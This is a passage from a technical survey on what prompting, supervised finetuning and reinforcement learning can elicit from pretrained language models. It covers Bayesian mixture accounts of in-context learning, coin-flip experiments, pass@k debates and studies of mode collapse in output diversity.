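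Some of that evidence supports them. A 2024 analysis of an Othello model found many narrow rules where a person would use one general rule, including a rule that covers only a move on square A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the two numbers. But the transformers that Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained kept five parallel processes almost completely separate, which is a counterexample to any universal version of the hypothesis.

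A more direct test on a language model would be to change the mechanism it uses to add pencils and check whether its sums of chickens change in the same way. If they don't, the two sums rely on different mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to be worst where training data are sparse, such as at the edge of scientific knowledge. A principle that is well documented in one field and rarely written about in another may therefore be a better test case than arithmetic about everyday objects.

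## What can a prompt select from a pretrained model, and what can it not?

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only elicit predictions that those weights already produce for some input. What a prompt can achieve depends on what pretraining covered and on how the model's predictions respond to evidence in the context.

### A mixture of sources

Internet text comes from many writers with different purposes. Let $c$ be the context, $u$ the text that follows it, and $z$ whatever distinguishes one source from another, such as the author or the task. The rules of probability give

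$$p(u\mid c)=\sum_z p(u\mid c,z)\,p(z\mid c),\qquad p(z\mid c)\propto p(c\mid z)\,p(z)$$

This is the earlier formula for mixing web pages with code, except that the sources are now authors or tasks instead of the developers' data sources. Each source starts with a weight $p(z)$, and the context raises the weight of the sources that were likely to produce it. If a prompt opens like a legal contract, most of the weight moves to lawyers, and the continuation reads like a contract. A model that matched its data distribution exactly would behave this way without special training.

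The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), by Xie, Liang and colleagues, with the first account of prompting in these terms. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model can infer something about the beliefs and goals of the writer of a context. The pseudonymous writer janus compared a base model to a simulator that can produce many characters without being any of them, in the online essay *Simulators* (2022).

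One objection is that the formula is true of every distribution over texts, because we could count each possible text as its own source. The formula therefore predicts nothing until we specify the sources and their starting weights, and nobody knows either for internet text.

Describing a model as simulating authors also suggests something about its internals that the formula doesn't establish, since even a lookup table could respond to prompts in this way. There is separate evidence that small transformers represent belief states, which would include the weights $p(z\mid c)$. The view also fits base models better than assistants, since Kang and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted human text much worse than base models did.

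### Two coins

Coin flips show how a prompt changes the weights. Suppose half of the pretraining sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A head is four times as likely from the second coin, so each head in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by four, and each tail divides them by four.

| Prompt | Weight on the 80% coin | Probability that the next flip is heads |
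|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Heads, tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0.80 | 0.68 |

After one head and one tail, the model gives heads a probability of 0.5, as it would for a fair coin. One more head raises this to 0.68, while the probability for a fair coin would stay at 0.5. The prompt has only made the two biased coins equally likely, rather than making the model act as a fair coin. If the model now generates a long sequence, its own first few flips soon make one biased coin much more likely than the other, and the sequence ends up with about 80% heads or about 20%.

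A longer demonstration makes the model more certain of a wrong answer, because the right one wasn't in its pretraining data. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about eight on average, and a difference of eight puts the odds at about 65,000 to one in favour of one of the biased coins over the other.

The result would be different if each pretraining sequence came from a coin with its own bias, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads would be $(h+1)/(n+2)$. With 50 heads and 50 tails in the prompt, another head raises this estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.505, so the prompt that fails on the first model works on this one.

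### Learning a task from examples

Xie and colleagues used the mixture view to explain few-shot prompting. One of their prompts gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, which GPT-3 completes with "Polish". They assume that each pretraining document has one hidden concept, such as "short biography", which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model that produces the text. To predict the text well, a language model has to infer the concept. A prompt with several examples of one task gives evidence about the concept they share.

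Such prompts hardly ever occur in real documents. A biography goes from name to nationality to occupation, but the prompt jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. These jumps are improbable under every concept and can distort the weights.

Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still wins, given enough examples, if each example provides enough evidence. For every wrong concept $\theta$, the condition is

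$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}KL_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side sums, over the $k$ tokens of an example, how much better the true concept $\theta^*$ predicts each token than $\theta$ does. The right side bounds the error caused by the unnatural joins between examples. When the condition holds, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they add terms only to the left side.

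The proof assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that the pretraining data includes the prompt's concept. To test the idea on trained models, the researchers generated a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. This learning depended on the hidden concepts being in the pretraining data.

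Larger models were better at using examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory did not predict. If all the models had matched the data exactly, they would have responded to every prompt the same way. But strings of unrelated examples are rare in the data, so models with the same loss can still respond to them differently.

### Which tasks a prompt can reach

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, asked when a prompt can make a pretrained model predict a target task as well as possible. They found that such a prompt exists for an ideal mixture predictor if the target is a single task to which pretraining gave some weight. A long enough sample from that task, used as the prompt, moves practically all the weight to it.

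An ideal predictor can learn a task from a long context even if the task was rare in pretraining. Suppose the task starts with a weight of one in a million, and each example favours it over the alternatives by one nat. After about 14 examples, it has as much weight as the alternatives. Real models are less certain to learn it, because a task that rare had almost no effect on their training loss.

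Under the theory, a prompt may be unable to select two kinds of target. The first is a task that had no weight in pretraining and needs different behaviour from every task that did. For a model pretrained on two biased coins, a fair coin is an example. If the coins' biases were instead drawn from the full range, a bias that happened not to appear in any training sequence would not be an obstacle.

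The other is a mixture of tasks. Suppose a model has been pretrained on coins of every bias, and we want it to predict sequences that come from either the 20% coin or the 80% coin, with equal probability. The ideal predictor keeps weight on both biases until the flips make one much more likely. To imitate it, the model would have to put all its weight on those two biases. But after any prompt, its weight forms a single peak around one bias. Longer prompts only narrow this peak, whose variance after $n$ flips is at most $1/(4n)$.

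On average, a prompt narrows a model's distribution over tasks, but an unusual prompt can widen it. Suppose 1% of coins always land tails and the rest are fair. Before any flips, the model assigns a 99% probability to the coin being fair. After seven tails in a row, it assigns 56% to the coin always landing tails and 44% to it being fair.

Genewein and colleagues also describe exceptions to the limit on mixtures. If the pretraining data consist of flips of two coins, a balanced prompt leaves the model predicting a mixture of the two. If the data include sequences that begin with a program and continue with that program's output, a prompt can contain a program for the desired mixture. A universal predictor, which gives some weight to every computable distribution, can be prompted to imitate any of them, though the prompt might have to be very long. Whether short prompts could do the same is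 an open problem.

The researchers call the example with programs artificial, but internet text contains similar cases, where people describe a procedure in words and then report what happened. A prompt could therefore say that someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps flipping it. Whether this works depends on how well the model learned to follow such descriptions. Nobody can list the tasks in a large model's pretraining data, so it is also hard to say what counts as a new task for it.

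### Ordinary tokens, soft prefixes and weight changes

The experiments tested these limits on small transformers and LSTMs pretrained on coins of every bias. One target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and the other was the mixture of two coins. The researchers tried every prompt of six flips. They also used gradient descent to tune "soft" prefixes, which are sequences of vectors that need not correspond to tokens. Finally, they changed some or all of the models' weights.

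For the single coin, even the best six flips fell short, as expected from so little evidence. After five tails and one head, the first predicted chance of heads is 0.25, and another head raises it to 0.33. After 80 tails and 20 heads, it would be 0.206, and another head would barely change it.

Soft Prompting, the most flexible kind of soft prefix, replaces the vectors that the model normally computes from tokens. It reached the best possible performance with six vectors, while two more restricted kinds of soft prefix didn't reach it. The researchers tuned the Soft Prompting prefix on sequences of 50 flips. The tuned vectors put the transformer into internal states that no sequence of flips produced, but it still predicted well for 200 flips.

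For the mixture of two coins, no type of prefix reached the optimum. Soft Prompting improved on the model without a prefix, but a gap to the optimum remained even when the researchers lengthened the prefix from 6 to 25 vectors. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, and so did LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to some of a network's weight matrices. The researchers tried LoRA only on the transformer.

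The theory covers only prompts made of ordinary tokens, not soft prefixes. In another experiment, the researchers tuned soft prefixes for an untrained transformer with random weights. With the right prefix, it predicted coins of every bias and the mixture of two coins quite well, though its predictions got worse quickly beyond 50 flips. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. A soft prefix can therefore do more than select an ability that came from pretraining, so success with one is weak evidence about what a model learned in pretraining.

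### Why a good prompt can look wrong

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* by Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), a companion study that first appeared in February 2025, found that showing typical examples of a task is often not the best way to prompt for it.

In one of its experiments, the pretraining data come from coins that land heads 20% or 70% of the time, and the target is the 70% coin. A typical sample of ten flips from that coin has seven heads, which makes the odds about 340 to one in its favour. Ten heads in a row make the odds about 276,000 to one, even though the coin would produce such a run less than 3% of the time. The best prompt is the one that most clearly rules out the alternatives, so we can't recognise it without knowing what they are.

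When the target was a 60% coin, which wasn't in the pretraining data, the best prompts were even harder to interpret. Their share of heads had no clear relation to 60%, and their length varied erratically before they settled on all heads. The best prompts came to resemble the target only when all biases were equally common among the pretraining coins and the prompts were long enough.

The researchers found something similar in a simple game where a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. They pretrained models on games by players of different skill, from random choosers to experts. Each training sequence showed eight moves by a player and then 300 moves by an equally skilled player on two new machines. The best prompts led to higher winnings than expert demonstrations did. These prompts showed a player who hardly explored and mostly stuck with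 the machine that paid more. Expert demonstrations probably worked less well because an expert's first eight moves, which test both machines, look much like a beginner's. The best prompt achieved the same winnings as expert demonstrations four times as long.

Wenliang and colleagues then finetuned GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3 on film reviews and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many candidate prompts for positive and negative ones. The prompt that best predicted reviews of one sentiment didn't always express that sentiment. Searches based on 250 reviews rarely found the best prompt, and searches based on about 1,700 found it half the time. These results show a pattern similar to that of the coin experiments, but they don't show that the cause is the same, because real reviews don't fit those experiments' assumptions.

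### Do large models weigh evidence this way?

According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the early arguments for the Bayesian view came from toy domains. Larger models are harder to test because we don't know their starting weights. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) got around this by giving coin flips to pretrained language models with up to 12 billion parameters, including several base models.

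Before seeing any flips, all the models favoured heads. Base models gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% regardless of how often the prompt said the coin lands heads. The researchers call these starting points poorly calibrated, which is true of them as descriptions of coins. But a base model is trained to predict what people write after "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and writers may well choose heads more often than real coins land heads.

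Actual flips in the prompt worked better than the description. Three were enough for a clear improvement, though even 100 didn't bring the models fully to the right distribution. To see how the predictions changed as flips were added, the researchers used sequences in which the coin switched from 75% to 25% heads after 50 flips. They compared the models with a Bayesian predictor that keeps running counts of heads and tails and multiplies both counts by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip. With $\gamma=1$, every flip has equal weight.

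The values of $\gamma$ that best fitted the base models ranged from 0.33 to 0.88. This discount is severe, though Gupta and colleagues describe it as slight. The counts level off at a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips, which is about 1.5 for the lowest value and 8 for the highest. Forgetting old flips makes sense if the source may change, as it did in this test and often does in real text, but it keeps these models from building up evidence over a long prompt the way the theory's ideal predictor does. Larger Pythia models used the flips no better than smaller ones.

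Post-trained models also depart from the ideal. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven of them, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on sequences of 100 flips. The smaller models often changed their predictions too little, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. In another test, the models read a person's film ratings, inferred which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted a further rating. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. In the mixture formula, better weights on the sources would automatically improve the prediction.

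Newer models do much better when they can reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a set of invented protein classes, the probabilities of various measurements for each class, and a series of results. Without reasoning, the models' stated probabilities for the classes soon moved far from those Bayes' rule gives. With reasoning, three recent open models gave almost exactly the right probabilities. When they made the calculation too hard to solve by formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with reasoning alone but succeeded once it could run code.

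*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measured how many examples a description of a task is worth. In its theory, prompting is also limited by doubt about whether the description applies to the task. When a task has five unknown numbers, a precise description that always applies is worth about 106 examples to an ideal predictor. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to a different task, it is worth only 4.7 examples, and making it more precise hardly helps. Without examples, the predictor has no evidence that the description applies, so it has to allow for other tasks. Examples provide that evidence, and after 100 of them the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5.

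How much a model relies on a description also depends on its training. The researchers trained small transformers on data in which 10% of descriptions were irrelevant. When tested on descriptions that were all relevant, the models still discounted them by about the same amount and got only 60% of the possible benefit. A prompt without examples could not correct this.

They then asked six language models to estimate an unknown average from a few noisy numbers. The prompt included a range for the average that was as informative as 36 numbers. An ideal predictor gained the equivalent of 34.6 numbers from this range. The five models tested without reasoning each gained less than a third as much. With reasoning, four of the six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, made almost the same predictions as the ideal predictor.

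Nguyen and colleagues also tried telling the models that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong. An ideal predictor would now gain as much from the sentence as from seeing 5 more numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 gained that much with reasoning, but only the equivalent of about 1 number without it. With reasoning, they relied less on the sentence when the numbers contradicted it.

These results show that recent models can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt states the probabilities and they can reason before answering. The mixture view describes a different ability, in which the model weighs sources that nobody has listed within each next-token prediction. The tests without reasoning come closer to measuring this ability, and even the newest models made too little use of precise descriptions in them. But post-training has changed all of these models, so we can't infer from their failures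 how well a large base model would do.

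## What does finetuning add, select or suppress?

Finetuning can produce behaviour that prompting can't. In the coin experiments, changing the weights let a small transformer predict the mixture of two coins, which it didn't do perfectly with any prompt or soft prefix. We can't infer from this result what finetuning usually does to a large model. It could teach the model something new, make an existing behaviour more common, or make other behaviours so rare that users never see them. The effect depends partly on the method, because supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning train the model towards different distributions.

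### Two training targets

In supervised finetuning, developers collect prompts with example responses and continue next-token training on the responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model minimizes it by matching the distribution that the examples come from. With enough examples and a flexible enough model, the base model's predictions wouldn't matter, but they matter a great deal when there are only a few thousand examples, because so few examples do little to determine how the model should respond to other prompts.

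In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses $y$ and a reward $r(y)$ scores them. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which may be the base model or an already finetuned one. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is

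$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, we can rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three responses, only the third gets a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

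| Response | Base probability | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.65 |

The first two responses keep their ratio of 5 to 3 because they receive the same reward. A fourth response with a base probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

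A softmax head never outputs an exact zero, so for real models the limit is practical. Suppose a rewarded response has a base probability of one in a billion. With $\beta=0.05$, the formula multiplies its weight by about 485 million, which gives it a probability of about a third at the optimum. But the algorithm can only reward responses that the model generates, and the model would generate this one only about once in a billion attempts. Many recent projects drop the penalty, so the formula no longer applies to them, but the algorithm still learns only from responses that the model produces.

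### How short a program can be

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a strong assistant with only 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Other researchers supported it by finetuning less than 1% of a model's weights or by using a well-designed prompt to get a base model to follow instructions.

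Critics took the hypothesis to imply that a little finetuning should bring a model to its best performance. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) found that on many tasks it doesn't. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) found that retraining only the output layer wasn't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, published in February 2026, blames the dispute on undefined terms such as "knowledge" and replaces them with a length. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $T$ a task and $\delta$ a target score. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with access to the weights:

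$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that otherwise need a long program can be done by a short program that uses a pretrained model.

No algorithm can compute this minimum, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the shortest for each score. Some programs contain a prompt, others contain training examples and finetune the model when they run, and others contain a small set of extra weights. The model itself and the Python libraries don't count towards the length. The programs store text compressed with the model's predictions, so an example of 100 tokens with a loss of 2 bits per token takes up about 200 bits.

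The table gives some of the measured lengths for models that had been through pretraining but not post-training.

| Model and task | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 72.2% | 545 bytes |
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 78.4% | about 151 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 34.4 BLEU | 499 bytes |
| Olmo 3 7B, school mathematics | 67.6% | about 625 kilobytes |
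| Olmo 3 7B, following instructions | 68.5% | about 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B, school mathematics | 58.4% | about 6.2 gigabytes |

Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A 545-byte program, about the size of a short paragraph, can't teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo 3 32B must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. A model with the same 7-billion-weight architecture but random weights never solved more than 1.1%.

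In the last row, by contrast, the best program was as long as the model itself, since SmolLM3's three billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Every measured length is only an upper limit, so a shorter program might exist. Finding a short program therefore supports the hypothesis, but failing to find one can't refute it. The length also leaves out the effort of finding the program, so a 500-byte prompt counts as simple even if it took thousands of finetuning experiments to discover.

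For post-trained models, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the score, so post-training made good performance much easier to reach. It also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on mathematics, which suggests that it did more than make existing abilities easier to reach. But the post-training data of both model families included the training examples for the mathematics and instruction-following tests, which may explain part of both effects.

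### Many attempts by the base model

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether post-training adds abilities when the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a math problem or runs tests on code. Developers used this method to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $s$ per attempt has a $1-(1-s)^k$ chance of solving it at least once. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

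The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, fell. The path-finding models discussed earlier changed similarly during finetuning, getting better on most prompts and worse on the rest.

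Lucky guesses explain little of the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K school problems that it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where a model can hardly pass all the tests by guessing. Lower randomness doesn't fully explain the trained models' loss of variety either, because they still fell behind when the researchers raised their sampling temperature to match the base models' entropy. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt performance about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

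Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what these trained models can do. One argument for this is that a base model predicts the trained model's solutions well. On two competition problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was at the low end of the range for its own responses.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on one unusual step, to which the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000. That step adds only 0.009 nats to the average loss, so the perplexity rises by less than 1%. The whole solution could therefore have low perplexity under the base model even if the model would almost never take that step.

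Other researchers report that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which pass@$k$ rose substantially after training. It argues that training makes the model better at simple steps it can already do, so it can combine them into solutions the base model lacked. This is plausible because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends on how many attempts we allow the base model.

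The choice of training problems may explain some of the disagreement. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If the responses all fail or all succeed, the differences are zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves in some attempts but not others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, claiming that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model.

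### Why reinforcement learning works so quickly

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, October 2025) presents a theory of how selection alone can take a model from guessing to perfect answers. The theory assumes that the pretraining data already contain correct worked solutions to a task, but only rarely.

The main task is parity, which asks whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A fraction $p$ of the training sequences work through the bits one at a time before giving the answer, and the rest give the answer immediately. A transformer learns the step-by-step sequences easily, since each step involves only two values. Learning to answer in one step is extremely hard, so the model guesses when it answers immediately.

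Next-token training also teaches the model how common each form is. It therefore writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, which gives an accuracy of $(1+p)/2$. Developers often use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The model then continues past the first bit only if continuing is more likely than stopping. The probability of continuing is $2p/(1+p)$, which exceeds one half only if $p$ is above 1/3. Below that threshold, the model always stops after the first bit and does no better than chance, even though it can solve the problem.

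Reinforcement learning changes the proportions. In the simplest version, the model generates responses, the developer keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. All the long solutions survive but only half of the guesses do, so the odds of a long response double in each round:

$$p_{n+1}=\frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

The next table works this out for data in which 5% of sequences are long.

| Round | Share of long responses | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
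|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 54.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 58.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 64.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 100% |

Tsilivis and colleagues proved the result for a simplified linear model and found the same threshold in transformers. When the inputs had 50 bits and a quarter of the training sequences were long, greedy decoding was still no better than chance after next-token training on about 13 million sequences. A comparatively tiny amount of reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100%, and the responses grew from one token to 50.

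Reinforcement learning fails if pretraining hasn't taught the model to write out worked solutions. When only 10% of the training examples for seven-digit multiplication included worked solutions, none of three runs learned to use them, and reinforcement learning couldn't help.

They also finetuned a small Llama model on school math problems, only 5% of which included the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly brought it up to the level of a model finetuned on full reasoning. It then kept improving and wrote solutions unlike those in the finetuning data. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its pretraining, but they didn't test this.

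In the parity experiment, the model seems to the user to gain a new ability, but it only becomes more likely to give responses it could already produce. This explanation fits Yue and colleagues' results better than the claim that reinforcement learning discovers new reasoning does. But the theory assumes that the data contains complete solutions, so it can't rule out that models also learn to combine steps in ways that don't appear in the data.

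### Fewer distinct answers after post-training

Kang and colleagues' finding that post-trained models imitate people less well than base models also holds for opinion surveys. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of models on 59 questions from a 2019 American survey about economics. In the emulation task, the model answered each question 100 times as a participant, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In the estimation task, the model stated what percentage of people would choose each option. Both tasks covered the general public and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

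The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, so lower is better. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.271.

| Model | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

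Base models were better at emulation in every comparison, but by this measure they barely beat assigning equal probability to every answer. They did clearly better on a second measure, which penalises an answer less if it is close to the right one on the scale.

Post-trained models kept giving similar answers to the same question, even though they were sampled at a high temperature to encourage variety. For Qwen3 14B, the average word overlap between two responses to the same question rose from 0.076 in the base model to 0.368 after post-training, where 1 means the same set of words. Some of the base model's variety is noise, since about 18% of its responses were unusable. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between social groups by a factor of about two, whereas base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

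When asked for percentages, however, the post-trained models usually did better, though the two 7-billion-weight models were about even. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version for comparison, did best, at 0.142. Post-training makes a model's own answers a poor sample of the range of human opinion, but it doesn't seem to erase the model's information about that range.

The same gap appears with much simpler distributions. *Sample What You Say* (2026), by Arabi, Smith and Yadav, describes a small instruction-tuned Qwen model that correctly stated the type and parameters of most distributions in its prompts but couldn't sample from them. When told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked to flip it, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger models did no better on unfamiliar types of distribution.

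Arabi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reduce the problem. Scoring each answer as right or wrong can't work here, because both heads and tails are valid. Their reward for a response with outcome $x_i$ is

$$A_i=2\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where $q$ is the target distribution and $\hat p_{-i}$ is the frequency of that outcome among the other responses to the same prompt. An outcome earns a positive reward when it is too rare and a negative one when it is too common. After training, the probability of heads was 4.1%. So reinforcement learning can make a model match a distribution if the reward measures how often each answer occurs. Ordinary rewards for correctness or quality don't.

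### Does finetuning have to reduce diversity?

Researchers call the loss of variety mode collapse. Two 2026 papers seem to disagree about whether more finetuning makes it worse.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) reports that finetuning can suppress variety in a model's writing. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to write stories and measured how much features such as location and genre varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training, larger models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. When the researchers did their own finetuning, diversity fell as the number of training examples grew and as the models fitted those examples better.

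They explain this by separating what a response is about from how it is written. Developers usually want finetuning to change only how the model writes, but the examples cover a narrow range of subjects, and the model learns that too. To prevent this, they put a short description of each document's content before its text during pretraining. During finetuning, the loss excludes the descriptions, so the model is trained to write well about a given subject but not to prefer certain subjects. For a model with 2.5 billion weights, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity.

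In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026), Skobelev, Fithian and Han argue that supervised finetuning has no built-in tendency towards collapse. They measure diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to one prompt are the same:

$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ is the model's. A collision ratio $R$ above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. With $R=2$, the model has half as many effective choices as the target. Long texts almost never match exactly, so for them a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces the exact-match test.

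They prove that the gap can't be large if the model fits its target well:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The proof uses pairs of responses. The collision probability is the average, over pairs, of a score between 0 and 1, so it can't differ between two distributions by more than the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs. The KL divergence for a pair is twice that for a single response, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-response KL divergence.

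The guarantee is weak for most practical purposes. If two people give the same answer 5% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, the bound allows the model's answers to match anywhere from 0% to 15% of the time. Like the coverage guarantee, it weakens as responses get longer, and it places no limit on the match rate once the KL divergence over a whole response reaches 1 nat. A model can also have the right diversity without having a low KL divergence. In the earlier example of "tea", "coffee" and "water", the model swapped two of the probabilities, so its collision ratio was exactly 1 but its KL divergence was 0.25 bits.

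With limited data, the average collision ratio over many finetuning runs splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance}+\|b\|^2+2\,p\cdot b\Big]$$

The bias $b$ is the difference between the average model and the target. The first two terms can only make models more repetitive. For example, suppose the target is a fair coin. Half of the runs produce a model that gives heads a probability of 70%, and the other half produce one that gives heads 30%. The average model is correct, but each model is too predictable, and $R$ is 1.16. The third term can be negative, as when a model starts out spreading probability over many tokens that the target rarely uses.

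#### Synthetic languages

Skobelev and colleagues first tested this on two artificial languages with known probabilities, training 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes for each language. In one language, the models started from random weights, and they were too varied after training on the smallest datasets and too repetitive after training on most of the larger ones. In the other, the researchers first trained the models to favour a few common tokens, then finetuned them. At the smallest dataset size, the finetuned models had an average collision ratio of about 4.5, mostly because the runs differed so widely. In both languages, the ratio approached 1 as the data grew.

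#### Surveys and programs

The next experiment finetuned four instruction-tuned models on answers to three surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one question. The table gives the median collision ratio before finetuning and after finetuning on the largest dataset.

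| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 |

About 3,000 answers were enough to bring every median within 10% of the human level. Finetuning on fewer could make the match worse. On the GSS, the smaller Qwen model started with the right diversity, rose to a ratio of 2.22 early in finetuning, and then recovered.

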